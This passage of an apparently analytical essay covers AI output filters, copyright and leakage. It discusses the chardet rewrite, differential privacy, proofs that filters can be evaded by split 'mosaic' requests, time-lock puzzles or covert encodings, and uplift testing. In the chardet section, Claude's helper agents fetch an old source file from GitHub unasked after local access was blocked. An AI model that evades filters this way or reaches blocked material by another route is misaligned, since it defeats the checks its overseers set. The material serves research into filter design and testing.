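Ross's system wrote no summaries, so its case doesn't settle whether a model infringes when it summarises a book or an article. Two federal judges in New York addressed that question in autumn 2025. Both were ruling on motions to dismiss, where a judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and asks only whether the claim could succeed. Neither judge found that a summary infringed or decided whether fair use would excuse it.

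On 27 October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein let a claim over ChatGPT's outputs proceed in authors' combined cases against OpenAI in New York. The plaintiffs had supplied examples of those outputs, including a detailed summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. Stein found that a reader could reasonably consider the summary substantially similar to the novel, since it reproduced the plot, characters and themes. An earlier group of authors had argued in California that everything a model writes after training on their books is an infringing adaptation. A judge dismissed that claim in 2024 because they had not identified any output similar to their books.

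That standard is demanding for anyone who summarises fiction. An encyclopedia entry on a novel also retells the plot and names the characters, and few people consider it piracy. Fair use may distinguish the entry from piracy, but a filter cannot easily apply a defence that depends on purpose and market harm.

The other ruling came in *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*. A group of news publishers sued Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, over answers that reproduced their articles and summaries that they said replaced them. Cohere asked the court to dismiss the claim about summaries, arguing that they conveyed facts in a different style. Judge Colleen McMahon refused on 13 November 2025. She found it plausible that the publishers' examples, which mixed copied phrases with close paraphrase, took more than the facts.

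Her decision is consistent with *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), an older case about summaries written by people. A company sold English abstracts of Japanese news articles. The appeals court agreed that the facts were free to use, but found that most of the abstracts infringed because they followed the articles' structure and came close to being translations. These cases make it risky to rely on the view in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* that a mainly factual news article is protected only against verbatim copying, because a summary can also infringe by following the article's selection and order of facts too closely.

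### The European position on software

EU law draws a firmer line around what a program does. World Programming wrote software that could run programs written for SAS Institute's statistics package. It had studied a licensed copy of the package and had no access to the source code. In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a program's functionality, its programming language and the format of its data files are not forms of expression that the EU's software directive protects. A licensed user may watch and test a program to learn the ideas behind it, and a contract cannot take that right away. (The US court in *Bowers v. Baystate* enforced exactly such a contract.)

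Individual keywords and commands in SAS's manual get no protection, but the author's choice, order and combination of words may be protected. A specification written from observing SAS's software would therefore be safe, but one assembled from sentences in the manual would not, even if both described the same functions.

### What a filter designer can use

A filter that searches for shared wording will miss some infringing text. The claim over the summary of *A Game of Thrones* survived a motion to dismiss without depending on long quotations, and Comline's abstracts were in a different language from the originals. To catch such cases, a filter would also need to compare plot, structure and the order of points, but it would then flag many lawful summaries too.

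Filtration can reduce those false positives. Before comparing an answer with a protected text, a designer can discount material that anyone may use, such as standard phrases, required file formats and quotations from public documents. When the protected text is based on one that anyone may use, the filter can compare the answer with both, as Bibas did. All seven main words in the invented memo question appear in the headnote, but only three appear in the decision, which suggests that the question came from the headnote. If the question had matched both texts equally well, the comparison would not have shown which one it came from.

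But a filter that checks only the answer cannot determine where it came from. A writer who had read only the decision about the wet floor might independently write the same thirteen-word question, much as Davidian's microcode came to resemble Intel's. That writer would not infringe. Within one call, the service may have a record of the writer's source, because the user has pasted the headnote into the request. It has no such record for a description the user brings from another company's model.

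## Judging software rewritten by AI models

In March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a free software library, had an AI model rewrite it and then changed its licence. Unlike Altai's rewritten component, chardet's new version came from a model that had probably learned the old code in training, and the man using the model had maintained that code for over ten years.

### The chardet dispute

Chardet guesses a file's character encoding, which determines which bytes stand for which letters. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 as a Python version of a Mozilla library, and Dan Blanchard has maintained it since 2012. It carried the LGPL, a licence that lets other programs use the library but requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep it under the LGPL, a condition known as copyleft. The MIT licence lets people do almost anything with the code if they keep the copyright notice. *Ensuring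 Open Source Integrity* (2026) classes the LGPL as "weak copyleft" and MIT as permissive.

The LGPL had kept chardet out of Python's standard library, the set of modules that comes with every installation. As late as 2021, Blanchard wrote that "we don't really have a way to relicense it" (quoted in Corbet, 2026, *The relicensing of chardet*). To relicense it, he needed either the consent of everyone who held copyright in the code or new code that did not derive from the old.

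Blanchard chose to start from new code. In *chardet rewrite controversy*, he says he wrote a list of requirements and a design document, then had Claude work in an empty repository with instructions not to use any LGPL code. The rewrite took five days. On 2 March he released version 7.0.0, which chardet's *Changelog* (2026) describes as a "ground-up, MIT-licensed rewrite" with the same name and public interface, 41 times faster than version 6.

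Two days later Pilgrim objected on the project's GitHub page. He wrote that the maintainers had no right to change the licence and that their claim of a complete rewrite was irrelevant, because they had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code". Willison (2026) quotes Blanchard's reply in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a "clean room" implementation*. Blanchard conceded that there had been no clean-room separation, but called the clean room "a means to an end, not the end itself". As evidence that he had reached the same end, he cited JPlag, a code plagiarism detector, which found at most 1.29% similarity between the new version and the previous one.

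Pilgrim overstates his argument, since Altai and Connectix both won without having to show that their programmers had never seen the original. But Blanchard didn't use a clean room, so he can't cite his process as proof, and his case depends heavily on the results of his measurement.

### What a low similarity score shows

JPlag converts each program into a series of tokens that stand for its grammatical parts, ignoring names, comments and layout. It then looks for runs of tokens that both programs share and reports how much of each program those runs cover. Take a few lines from a version of the plant-watering program:

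```
for plant in plants:
    days = today - plant.watered
    if plant.potted:
        days = days * 2
```

In simplified form, the tokens are *loop, assignment, condition, assignment*. Someone who renames every variable gets the same tokens, so JPlag still finds the copy. Someone who calculates the days in a single formula, with a multiplier of 2 for pots and 1 for everything else, gets different tokens, although every plant ends up with the same number. (Four tokens would be too few to count in any case. By default JPlag ignores shared runs of fewer than 12 tokens in Python.)

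JPlag found almost no similarity between chardet 6.0.0 and 7.0.0, while most consecutive releases before version 6 were over 80% similar. It found only three matches, totaling 47 tokens, and Blanchard published all of them. One consists of import statements, another consists of routine code for a command-line tool, and the third matches a list of language codes with some unrelated settings.

He also reported an average similarity of 0.04%, which deserves less weight because a low average can make a program look new even when it keeps old code. Version 6.0.0 averaged only 3.3% similarity to 5.2.0 because Blanchard had added so much new material, but its maximum was 80% because the detection code had carried over unchanged.

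A more basic limitation is that JPlag compares code close to the level of individual instructions. Corbet points out that a translation of chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, would score low even though most people would call it derived from the original. Blanchard therefore compared the designs as well. The old program ran dozens of detectors side by side, each with its own running score, while the new one passes the text through twelve stages in sequence. He found the same basic techniques in the encoding detectors of Firefox, Google and IBM, and concluded that detecting encodings requires them. IBM's detector is weaker support than the other two because it drew on the same Mozilla research paper as chardet. NEC used Davidian's microcode to make the same argument as Blanchard.

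Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, tested how much a low score can prove. They had coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run programs, rewrite six copyleft Python projects with the original code in the same working folder, which a clean-room process would forbid. Of the 54 rewrites in which the agent was free to reorganise the whole program, 42 scored below 25% similarity to the original on JPlag, and six scored below 5%. Rewrites of different projects scored up to 10.5% against each other, so a rewrite made with access to the original can score as low against it as an unrelated program would.

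The scores also varied a great deal from run to run. The researchers gave each combination of agent and project three identical runs, and in 7 of the 18 combinations the results fell on both sides of the 25% line. Differences between identical runs accounted for 61% of the variation in scores, compared with 14% for the project and under 1% for the agent. A single published score could therefore have been quite different on another run, and readers can't tell whether there were other runs.

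Moumoula and colleagues then looked for better clues to a program's origin, such as the outside libraries it uses and its distinctive strings and numbers. The rewrites kept 54% of the original's outside libraries, far more than unrelated projects shared with it. This is not strong evidence of copying, because programs that the researchers wrote for the same tasks without the original at hand often shared as many. The AUC for telling the two groups apart was 0.45 for libraries and 0.40 for the wider set of clues, no better than guessing, though the estimates are rough because there was only one such program per project. Tools built to detect related code also perform poorly. In *Launder-Bench* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026), the best method that could handle every pair of programs reached an AUC of 0.66.

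So Blanchard's low score is weak evidence that the new code is independent, but better evidence about whether any protected expression from the old code survives in it. A program without substantial similarity to the original doesn't infringe, however its author worked. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the current LGPL, said in a comment quoted by Willison that he saw no basis for requiring the LGPL, because as far as he knew nobody had identified protected expression from the old code in version 7.0.0. The open-source lawyer Heather Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, thinks this is probably right.

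### A writer that already knows the original

Blanchard tested Claude's knowledge of chardet by having it describe the library without source code or web searches. Claude explained the design in detail, including how two tables work together to rule out encodings. But it left out several components, got a formula wrong and made up names for states that have only numbers in the real code. Blanchard concluded that Claude understood the architecture but was not a reliable copy of the code. The test is weaker evidence for the second part of that conclusion, because he asked for a description and not for the code itself.

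Claude also opened old files during the rewrite. Blanchard published the transcripts, and his log lists five files. He had asked for three because he had written nearly all of their contents, and Claude read a fourth to check the interface. More seriously, helper agents that Claude had launched fetched the fifth without being asked, reading all 567 lines of `universaldetector.py`, which coordinated the old detectors. On the first day Blanchard had blocked attempts to open his local copy of the old code, but nothing stopped the agents from getting the file from GitHub.

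Claude had finished the new detection engine two days earlier, so the file can't have influenced it. Claude did write compatibility code afterwards with the whole file in its input. Blanchard notes that `git blame`, a command that lists who last changed each line, attributes 510 of the file's 567 lines to him. The command is a poor guide to where code came from, because it attributes a line Pilgrim wrote to Blanchard even if Blanchard only renamed a variable in it. It also credits Blanchard with all 3,931 lines of version 7.0.0, which Claude wrote.

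Linux kernel developers discussed the case that month on their mailing list, in the thread *Re: LLM based rewrites*. H. Peter Anvin (2026) wrote that the process was "most definitely" not a clean room, but that a clean room is only the "gold standard" and other ways of rewriting software can be lawful. James Bottomley (2026) agreed and said that once someone has seen the original, the burden shifts to them to prove that similar work contains none of it. That describes the practical difficulty well, but the difficulty arises only if the works are similar.

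Steven Rostedt (2026) then suggested having one AI system read the original and write instructions for a second system, which would produce the code. Bottomley thought a court would accept that as a clean room, since one could demonstrate the separation, but expected it to cost far more than what Blanchard did. David Alan Gilbert (2026) raised the harder problem that the second system may have already seen the original code in training.

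Theodore Ts'o (2026) cited research in which a Claude model reproduced 96% of the first Harry Potter book. He raised the possibility that a model with that kind of memory, given a specification of code it had learned, might produce code too similar to the original, whether or not the process qualified as a clean room. He added that someone could keep revising the code until the resemblance was gone. People can do this without AI, and it might be hard to prove, but AI makes it easier at scale.

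The finished code has to be checked as well as the specification, because a model may copy code it remembers. Even a specification that contains only chardet's purpose and public interface could prompt the model to fill in the rest from memory, and a filter on the specification would find nothing.

Ideally, one would compare that code with what the same model would have written if it had never seen chardet. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* turns this counterfactual into a formal definition. NEC could hire an engineer who had never seen Intel's microcode, but a capable model that has never seen a library with 130 million downloads a month would be much harder to find. Rostedt's arrangement is more convincing for a company's private code, which a model can't have learned unless the code leaked or the company supplied it.

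### Rewrites as a service

Malus, a website by the engineers Dylan Ayrey and Mike Nolan, sells Rostedt's idea to the public. The law firm Marks & Clerk, in *Can AI legally clone open source*, describes it as a "Clean Room as a Service" that purports to recreate open-source packages without copying their code, and so without their licence conditions. *Could AI Reverse Engineer Open Source Into the Public Domain* calls it a mock site for a fake service. According to 404 Media's *This AI Tool Rips Off Open Source Software Without Violating Copyright*, it is satire, but it also works and belongs to a real company that takes money for rewrites. Its low price casts doubt on Bottomley's argument about cost, at least for small packages. Gilbert's objection would still apply, because open-source packages are the programs most likely to be in a model's training data.

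*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls chardet the first high-profile case in which AI made this kind of relicensing practical. The paper argues that replacing a large copyleft program used to take skilled engineers years, and that this effort protected the licence as much as any court did. It does not claim that the method succeeds legally. Meeker doubts that many companies will rewrite packages only to escape their licences, because they would then have to maintain a separate version, which almost always costs more than complying.

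No lawsuit or ruling over chardet appears to have followed. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* reports that some people in the GitHub discussion offered to fund a lawsuit. Pilgrim would also face the difficulty that his original was a port of Mozilla's library, so some of the design was never his. Blanchard later replaced the MIT licence with 0BSD, which doesn't require a copyright notice, to avoid the question of whether anyone can hold copyright in code that an AI model wrote. The package page for Blanchard's *chardet 7.7.0* (2026) shows that this version was released under 0BSD on 18 October 2026.

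Many critics objected mainly to the name. ShiftMag argues that if the code is independent, it should have its own identity. Blanchard kept the name so that existing users would get the faster version automatically. The choice of name matters for trust and perhaps for trademark law, but it doesn't affect whether the code copies anything.

### A checklist for judging a rewrite

Someone deciding whether to rely on a rewritten program can ask six questions:

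1. Which people had read the original, and what did they do in the rewrite? An exposed person who only reports bugs poses little risk. Blanchard knew the old code, wrote the design and reviewed the result, which are jobs that a clean room gives to different people.

2. Which models had seen the original? For popular public code, it is safest to assume that every model learned it in training. Files that a model opened during the work are a greater risk, since the exact text was in its input. An instruction not to look is weaker protection than a technical block.

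3. What does the specification contain? It can describe functions, interfaces and required file formats. Internal structure and distinctive wording need a reason to be there, and someone other than the author should check for them.

4. Which tests did the project reuse? Running the old tests on the new program only compares behaviour, but copying the test files copies code under the old licence. Tests can also carry expression across. If a test for the plant-watering program passes only when the fern's original verse appears, the second programmer has to reproduce the verse.

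5. How similar are the programs, and in what? A useful answer includes the maximum score and the matching passages, along with a comparison of the designs. It also includes scores for independent programs that do the same job, and for every version the model generated.

6. What records exist? In his first reply to Pilgrim, Blanchard wrote that he had started with "no access to the old source tree". Willison found one old file mentioned in the published plan, and the full transcripts later revealed four more. The law firm Reed Smith advises companies to document such projects carefully because it expects them to attract extra scrutiny. Chardet's changelog now marks each change that Blanchard or another contributor made "via Claude", which at least tells a reviewer which parts to check for material the model may have remembered.

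## What a check on single calls can guarantee

An output filter has to judge single answers that a user may later combine, whereas a court compares finished works. People who run databases faced this problem long before language models existed. A *statistical database* holds records about individuals but answers questions only about groups. Suppose six people work in an office, and anyone may ask for the total salary of any five or more of them. The total is 330,000 for all six and 272,000 for the five other than Anna. Subtracting one from the other shows that Anna earns 58,000, although the rules allowed both questions.

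### Auditing the questions

*Database Security* (2010) calls overlapping queries of this kind *trackers*. Raising the minimum group size doesn't stop them, because two queries can both cover large groups and still differ by one person (*Formal approaches to information hiding*, 2011).

The most direct response is *query auditing*, a form of stateful monitoring. The database's curator checks each new question against the ones already answered and refuses it if the answers together would expose someone's record. Here the curator would answer the first question and refuse the second.

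The auditor also has to consider what users already know. In *Securing Databases from Probabilistic Inference*, Guarnieri, Marinovic and Basin (2017) designed a system that provably prevents leaks even when users combine its answers with outside knowledge that makes a conclusion likely but not certain. However, they could make the system's reasoning fast only for a restricted class of cases.

Auditors can end up rejecting many queries when a database holds more than a few sensitive entries and users have background knowledge, according to *Preventing Inferences through Data Dependencies on Sensitive Data* (2022). Refusals can also leak information. Suppose a user has learned that the highest salary among Anna, Ben and Carla is 70,000, and then asks for the higher of Anna's and Ben's. An answer below 70,000 would show that Carla earns 70,000. If the auditor refuses only in that case, the refusal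 shows the same thing. Similarly, an assistant that refuses to comment only on the correct guess at the kettle's launch date reveals the date. The auditor can avoid this leak by deciding whether to refuse without looking at the data, but it then has to refuse some harmless questions as well.

Auditing also has limits that no rule can remove. *An operational architecture for privacy-by-design in public service applications* (2020) reports that deciding whether a set of queries is safe is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method handles every case quickly. It also describes a result by Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim that someone can reconstruct almost every record in a database of n people from slightly more than n random totals, unless the answers contain errors on the order of √n or larger. For 10,000 people, that means errors of around 100.

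*AuditLock* (2026), a paper on checking synthetic data before release, measured how much such a reconstruction recovers as the number of queries grows. With 400 rows, 40 queries recovered 64% of the hidden values on average, and 200 queries recovered 84%. If each value is a yes or a no, guessing gets half of them right. With 360 queries, half of the trials recovered every hidden value, and with 400, all of them did.

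### Noise and a budget

An early alternative to refusing was to calculate each answer from a random sample of the matching records, so that trackers gave unreliable results. *Differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, puts such inaccuracy on a mathematical footing. The curator adds enough random noise that no single record changes the chance of any outcome much. Let M be the randomised procedure that produces the answers, and let D and D′ be datasets that differ by one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

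Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ allows a small excess over the limit that ε sets. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, Anna's presence in the data can make any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely.

Suppose no salary exceeds 100,000 and the curator wants ε = 1 for each total. The standard method adds noise that averages 100,000 in size to each total. Subtracting one noisy office total from the other then gives a figure that is off from Anna's real salary by 150,000 on average. This much noise makes the totals for six people useless, but in a firm of 10,000 it shifts the average salary by only about 10.

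The protection weakens with repeated queries. Someone who asks for the same total 10,000 times and averages the answers removes most of the noise. The curator could record the question and always repeat the first answer, but people can phrase one question in many ways. *Formal approaches to information hiding* notes that if the query language is rich enough, no algorithm can always recognise two phrasings as equivalent. Differential privacy solves this by setting a budget for total privacy loss. With δ = 0, ten answers at ε = 0.1 each have a total privacy loss of at most 1, and the curator stops answering when the budget runs out.

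A language service could adopt the budget, but the noise would be harder to adapt. Noise works for salaries because analysts want the average and the curator protects the individual figures. The kettle's launch date is a single fact, and an answer vague enough to hide it from outsiders is no use to a colleague who needs it.

### Why a filter cannot judge meaning perfectly

A restriction on substance needs a filter that judges meaning. In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argued that no such filter can be perfect. They began with programs, which language models can write. Suppose a rule forbids programs that print the kettle's launch date, and a model writes a program that runs another program, X, and prints the date once X has finished. To apply the rule, the filter must determine whether X ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this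 for every X. Rice's theorem extends the result to any property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have it and others don't.

The theorem assumes unlimited memory and programs of any length, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows more exactly what the theorem rules out. If a model can produce every finite string, a filter that makes no mistakes exists only if some algorithm can decide which outputs break the rule. An algorithm can check outputs against a list of banned phrases, but none can decide for every program whether it takes a harmful action, and a filter that catches all the harmful programs must also block infinitely many harmless ones.

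Nearly all of those infinitely many programs may never come up. Amer and colleagues show that for any pattern of traffic and any error rate above zero, there is a filter that lets nothing forbidden through and wrongly blocks answers less often than that rate. This filter could in principle be a very long list of approved texts, but there is no general method for drawing one up. If outputs have a maximum length, even a perfect filter exists in principle.

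But a low average error rate offers little protection against people who search for the errors. If one call in 10,000 comes from an attacker and one in 20 of those calls succeeds, the service leaks five times per million calls, however well the filter handles ordinary traffic.

Glukhov and colleagues give another argument that works for outputs of limited length. They assume that the model can apply any encoding a user describes, and that a forbidden text is still forbidden after encryption if the recipient can decrypt it. The second assumption is reasonable for a restriction on substance. The sentence "The kettle comes in blue" could then mean "14 March" to a user with the right key. Any forbidden answer can be encoded as any harmless one. A filter that checks only the answer, without the user's key, cannot rule out a forbidden meaning, so it would have to block everything or nothing.

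This proves that any answer might hide a secret, but it doesn't show that many do. In ordinary traffic, a sentence about a blue kettle almost always has no hidden meaning. The proof also doesn't cover a filter that reads the request, which may visibly contain the instructions for the encoding. The assumption about the model was doubtful for most models in 2023, but models that can run code come much closer to meeting it.

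Both arguments concern a single answer. Glukhov and colleagues use *mosaic prompts* to mean requests, made in separate conversations, whose permitted answers add up to something forbidden. If nothing blocks the questions, even a filter that allows only two different answers can leak a whole text, one bit per answer. The user must know how to combine the answers, though. A model that gives out single letters reveals nothing of a poem to someone who would already need to know it to ask for the right letters.

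A service could avoid the problem by allowing only a fixed set of requests and answers and checking every combination in advance. That would reduce the model to a lookup table, and there might be too many combinations to check.

### Measuring what many answers leak together

These proofs don't tell a service how much it is leaking. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, proposed measuring what the user has learned instead of whether any one answer breaks a rule. Let *p* be the probability that the user gives to the correct answer to a forbidden question before the calls, and *p′* the probability afterwards. The leakage is

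p′ · log(p′ / p).

Take an outsider who initially considers every month equally likely for the kettle's launch, and use logarithms to base 2, so that the unit is bits:

| What the outsider has learned | Probability given to March | Leakage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1/12 | 0 |
| The launch is in the first half of the year | 1/6 | 0.17 |
| The launch is in the first quarter | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| The launch is in March | 1 | 3.58 |

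The logarithm alone would give a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% the same weight as a rise from 10% to 90%, because both are ninefold. Multiplying by the final probability gives the second rise a hundred times the weight of the first. By this measure, splitting up the questions extracted more from the tested models than a conventional method of bypassing their safeguards did.

*Information censorship* turns the measure into a guarantee. A filter provides (k, ε)-information censorship for a forbidden question if the expected leakage over k calls is at most ε, whichever questions the user asks and whatever the user believed beforehand, within a specified set of beliefs Φ. In symbols,

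sup E[leakage after k calls] ≤ ε,

where "sup" means the worst case over every starting belief in Φ and every choice of k questions. (This ε limits leakage in bits and is not the ε of differential privacy.)

A filter that checks each call separately can aim only for the k = 1 version of the guarantee. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if each answer leaks at most ε bits, k calls in separate conversations leak at most kε bits, plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. Ignoring that term, a limit of 0.1 bits per answer allows 3.6 bits after 36 calls, which is enough to reveal the month. To keep the total within 0.5 bits over 1,000 calls, the service would have to limit each answer to 0.0005 bits.

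The extra term can matter more than the sum. Suppose one answer gives the launch as two months after a trade fair, and another places the fair in January. An outsider with no idea of the fair's date learns nothing about the launch month from the first answer, and the second doesn't mention the launch. Together, the two answers reveal that the launch is in March. A filter that measured each answer separately would find no leakage in either.

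The 2025 paper also proves a limit on how useful a protected service can be. An honest user can learn a lot only if the useful knowledge differs from the forbidden knowledge, or if the answer makes an attacker more confident of something harmless. This limit applies to matched benign requests. For example, a caterer who needs to know the launch month wants the same information as the outsider, so if the outsider can learn only ε from a truthful answer, the caterer can't learn much more.

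To use the definition, a service would need to list its forbidden questions, specify what attackers might already believe and find the most revealing set of requests. That is feasible for a narrow question such as a kettle's launch month, but it is hard to see how anyone could do it for open-ended conversation. The service would also need to know k, which counts every call whose answers someone can pool, including calls from different accounts. The theorems deal with the worst case, so they don't show that an ordinary filter leaks close to the limit.

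### Filters with less computing power than the model

Checking even a single call can take more computation than a filter has available. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove this in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, using *time-lock puzzles*, which are quick to create but take a long series of steps to solve. A small example is to start with 2 and square it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 55. The results are 4, 16, 36, 31, 26 and so on, ending at 16. Someone who knows that 55 is 5 × 11 can skip most of the steps. When a number hundreds of digits long replaces 55, the puzzle's creator knows its factors, and cryptographers assume that nobody else has a shortcut.

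Ball and colleagues construct a model that can find a puzzle in an innocent-looking prompt, solve it and follow the request hidden inside. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one, because it doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. If the model and the user share a secret key, no filter that runs in a practical amount of time can distinguish the two.

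They prove something similar for output filters, even ones with more computing power than the model. In that proof, neither the model nor the filter can look up how harmful an answer is, and the harm depends on information that no efficient check can extract from the text.

The proofs show that such models can exist, not that anyone has deployed one, and Ball and colleagues concede that theirs may behave in a contrived way. They also note that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise, as when an answer repeats a known poem word for word. Their results apply to filters without access to the model's internal workings, so they leave open what a check could do with that access. Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters cannot achieve safety, which is true if safety means a guarantee for every possible model. But a filter that would fail against a purpose-built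 model may still stop most attacks on a real one.

### Near access-freeness

Guarantees are easier to obtain for restrictions on form, because a copy has to contain a good deal of the original. Vyas and colleagues based theirs on a comparison with a *safe* model, which has never had access to the work in question. A model p is *k-near access-free* if, for every protected work C, every prompt x and every possible output y,

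p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y | x).

The same factor limits the chance of producing any kind of copy. Suppose the safe model, which was not trained on the lighthouse poem, would write it by chance with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰. If k is 20, the real model writes it with probability at most 2⁻¹⁸⁰, which is still negligible. If a user pastes the poem into the prompt and asks for it back, the safe model copies it too, so the guarantee allows the copy. Vyas and colleagues compare this to pasting a text into a word processor, where nobody would blame the software for the copy.

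One of their methods divides the training data so that each protected work appears in only one half, then trains a model on each half. For every possible output, the combined model takes the lower of the two models' probabilities and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A poem that only one model has memorised should then become unlikely.

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) presents a more practical method. As it generates text, the method mixes the predictions of a strong ordinary model with those of a model trained only on openly licensed text, and a budget limits how far the mixture can move away from the second model. With Llama 3.1 70B as the strong model, the method eliminated at least 75% of the difference in copying between the two models. The mixture scored 4.02 out of 5 for fluency, against 3.0 for the openly licensed model alone, and ran only about 1.1 times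 slower than Llama. The main version limits the average divergence over possible answers, which is a weaker guarantee than the worst-case bound above. The budget also resets with every answer.

The computer scientist Aloni Cohen proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, revised in February 2026, that giving every answer a fresh budget undermines the guarantee. In Cohen's example, the safe model produces only random bits, so any particular 20-bit string has probability 2⁻²⁰. A model that always answers with 20 bits of the lighthouse poem is 2²⁰ times as likely to produce them, which is the most that k = 20 allows. A user could then recover an 8,000-bit poem with 400 prompts. A smaller k only slows this down. With k = 0.1, the model can give each correct bit with probability 53.6% instead of 50%, so a user can ask for each bit many times and take the more common answer.

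Cohen designed that model for the proof, and writes that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in many natural settings. Some experimental evidence suggests that repetition weakens this protection, though. In tests by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi that Cohen discusses, the chance that an image model would copy a target picture rose from 0.40% for one attempt to 13.64% over repeated attempts with the same caption. The researchers had changed Vyas and colleagues' algorithm in a way Cohen considers meaningful, so the result may not hold for the original.

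A single prompt can also defeat the method that combines two models, even if the prompt contains only unprotected ideas. Suppose one model has memorised the lighthouse poem and always recites it when given a description of its theme. The other has never seen the poem and gives it a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰. The lower of the two probabilities is then 2⁻²⁰⁰ for the poem and zero for every other text, because the first model writes only the poem. Rescaling these values to sum to 1 gives the poem a probability of 1, so the combined model recites it every time. The guarantee still holds, but k depends on the prompt in this method, and here it is 200. The upper bound on the probability of copying is therefore 2²⁰⁰ × 2⁻²⁰⁰ = 1, which places no limit on copying.

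This case is contrived too, since Cohen's training method stores every work in a table under its ideas. But it shows that a model can satisfy the definition and still fill in a clean description from memory, which was also the risk with chardet.

### Clean-room training

Cohen's alternative is based on comparing the text a user ends up with after any number of prompts with what the same user would have produced in a clean room. The clean room for a protected work c contains a model trained the same way on the same data, minus c and everything derived from it. A user is *β-blameless* if, for every protected work c, the chance of ending up with something substantially similar to c in its clean room is at most β, whatever else the user has read. Training is *(κ, β)-clean* if every β-blameless user has at most a κ chance of copying any protected work with the real model.

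Let τ be the probabilities of the user's final texts with the real model, τ₋c the same probabilities in the clean room for c, and Sim(c) the set of texts substantially similar to c. Leaving aside protected works that have no trace in the training data, the definition requires that

if τ₋c(Sim(c)) ≤ β for every protected work c, then τ(Sim(any protected work)) ≤ κ.

Whether someone is "blameless" depends on what they could produce in the clean room, whatever their motives. Someone who tries to extract the lighthouse poem without knowing its text counts as blameless because they would almost certainly fail there, so the guarantee limits what they can get from the real model. The guarantee doesn't apply to someone who pastes in the poem and asks for a copy, because they would succeed in the clean room too.

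Differential privacy can provide this guarantee if the noise goes into the training. The dataset must also be *golden*, meaning that at most one item in it derives from any given protected work. It may contain the lighthouse poem or a parody of it, but not both. Cohen proves that (ε, δ)-differentially private training on a golden dataset is (κ, β)-clean whenever

κ ≥ (e^ε · N + 1)β + Nδ,

where N is the number of protected works from which anything in the dataset derives.

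The proof uses the fact that removing one work and everything derived from it takes at most one item out of a golden dataset. The real dataset and the clean-room one therefore differ by at most one item, so differential privacy limits how much more likely any result can be with the real model than with the clean-room one. This limit covers a thousand prompts from twenty accounts as well as a single prompt, because everything users do with the trained model is further processing of the same protected output. The factor N comes from adding up the risk over all the works. Unlike a query budget, this guarantee doesn't require anyone to count calls or link accounts.

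However, the factor N means that β must be very small. With ε = 5, N = 200,000 and δ = 0, someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10% risk of copying needs a β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. (The paper gives about 10⁻⁶ for this case, which doesn't match its formula.) Cohen guesses that a conscientious person could achieve a β of around 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹, so even the toast requires a β near the limit of what he thinks is possible. Smaller datasets allow a larger β. With 10,000 works and ε = 1, a 1% risk requires a β of about 4 × 10⁻⁷. A company could fine-tune an existing model on a dataset of that size, but the guarantee would then cover only the fine-tuning data.

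Cohen thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but costly, and calls building one large enough to train a general-purpose model from scratch "hopeless". Neither the user nor anyone else can check whether the user is blameless.

The theorem covers only what a model learns in training. If the kettle's launch date appeared in just one training document, differentially private training would make the date equally hard to extract for outsiders and for colleagues who are entitled to it. If the assistant looks the date up in the company's files while it answers, the noise added during training does not protect the date.

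## Testing a filtered service against rewording and splitting

The proofs about single calls describe what could leak in the worst case. To measure how much a particular service leaks, testers have to try to extract restricted content from it under controlled conditions. Such tests are easy to get wrong. A tester might report that splitting succeeded on 80% of tasks even though the service would have answered most of them directly, or a free model could have done them without help.

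### Choosing the tasks

Suppose a newspaper's assistant must not solve the paper's prize crossword but may explain words and suggest synonyms. A tester wants to know whether readers can work out the solution from permitted answers.

The test works only if the service refuses the full task. If it solves the whole crossword on request, splitting up the request doesn't test the filter. In a 2025 study, Brown and colleagues found that two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of the questions in a leading misuse dataset without refusing. Glukhov and colleagues had used the same dataset to measure how much information leaks when requests are split.

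The task must also be one that a weaker model cannot do alone. Anyone can download an open model and remove its tendency to refuse, so if that model can do the task, an attacker doesn't need the service. The service still matters when the weaker model needs its answers to do the task. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that models that are safe on their own can be unsafe in combination.

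Finally, the task has to be possible. Testers can check this by trying it on a strong, unrestricted model. If that model also fails, the filter may not be the reason for a low score.

### Why uplift is the right measure

*Uplift* is the improvement that the service gives someone who already has the weaker model. For a set of tasks T, Brown and colleagues define it as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T),

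where r_attack is the share of tasks completed with the service's help and r_weak is the share the weaker model completes alone. Here are some invented results for 100 crossword clues:

| Method | Clues solved |
| --- | --- |
| Asking the assistant for the solution | 2 |
| Small free model alone | 30 |
| Small free model with the assistant's permitted answers | 55 |
| Assistant with its restrictions switched off | 90 |

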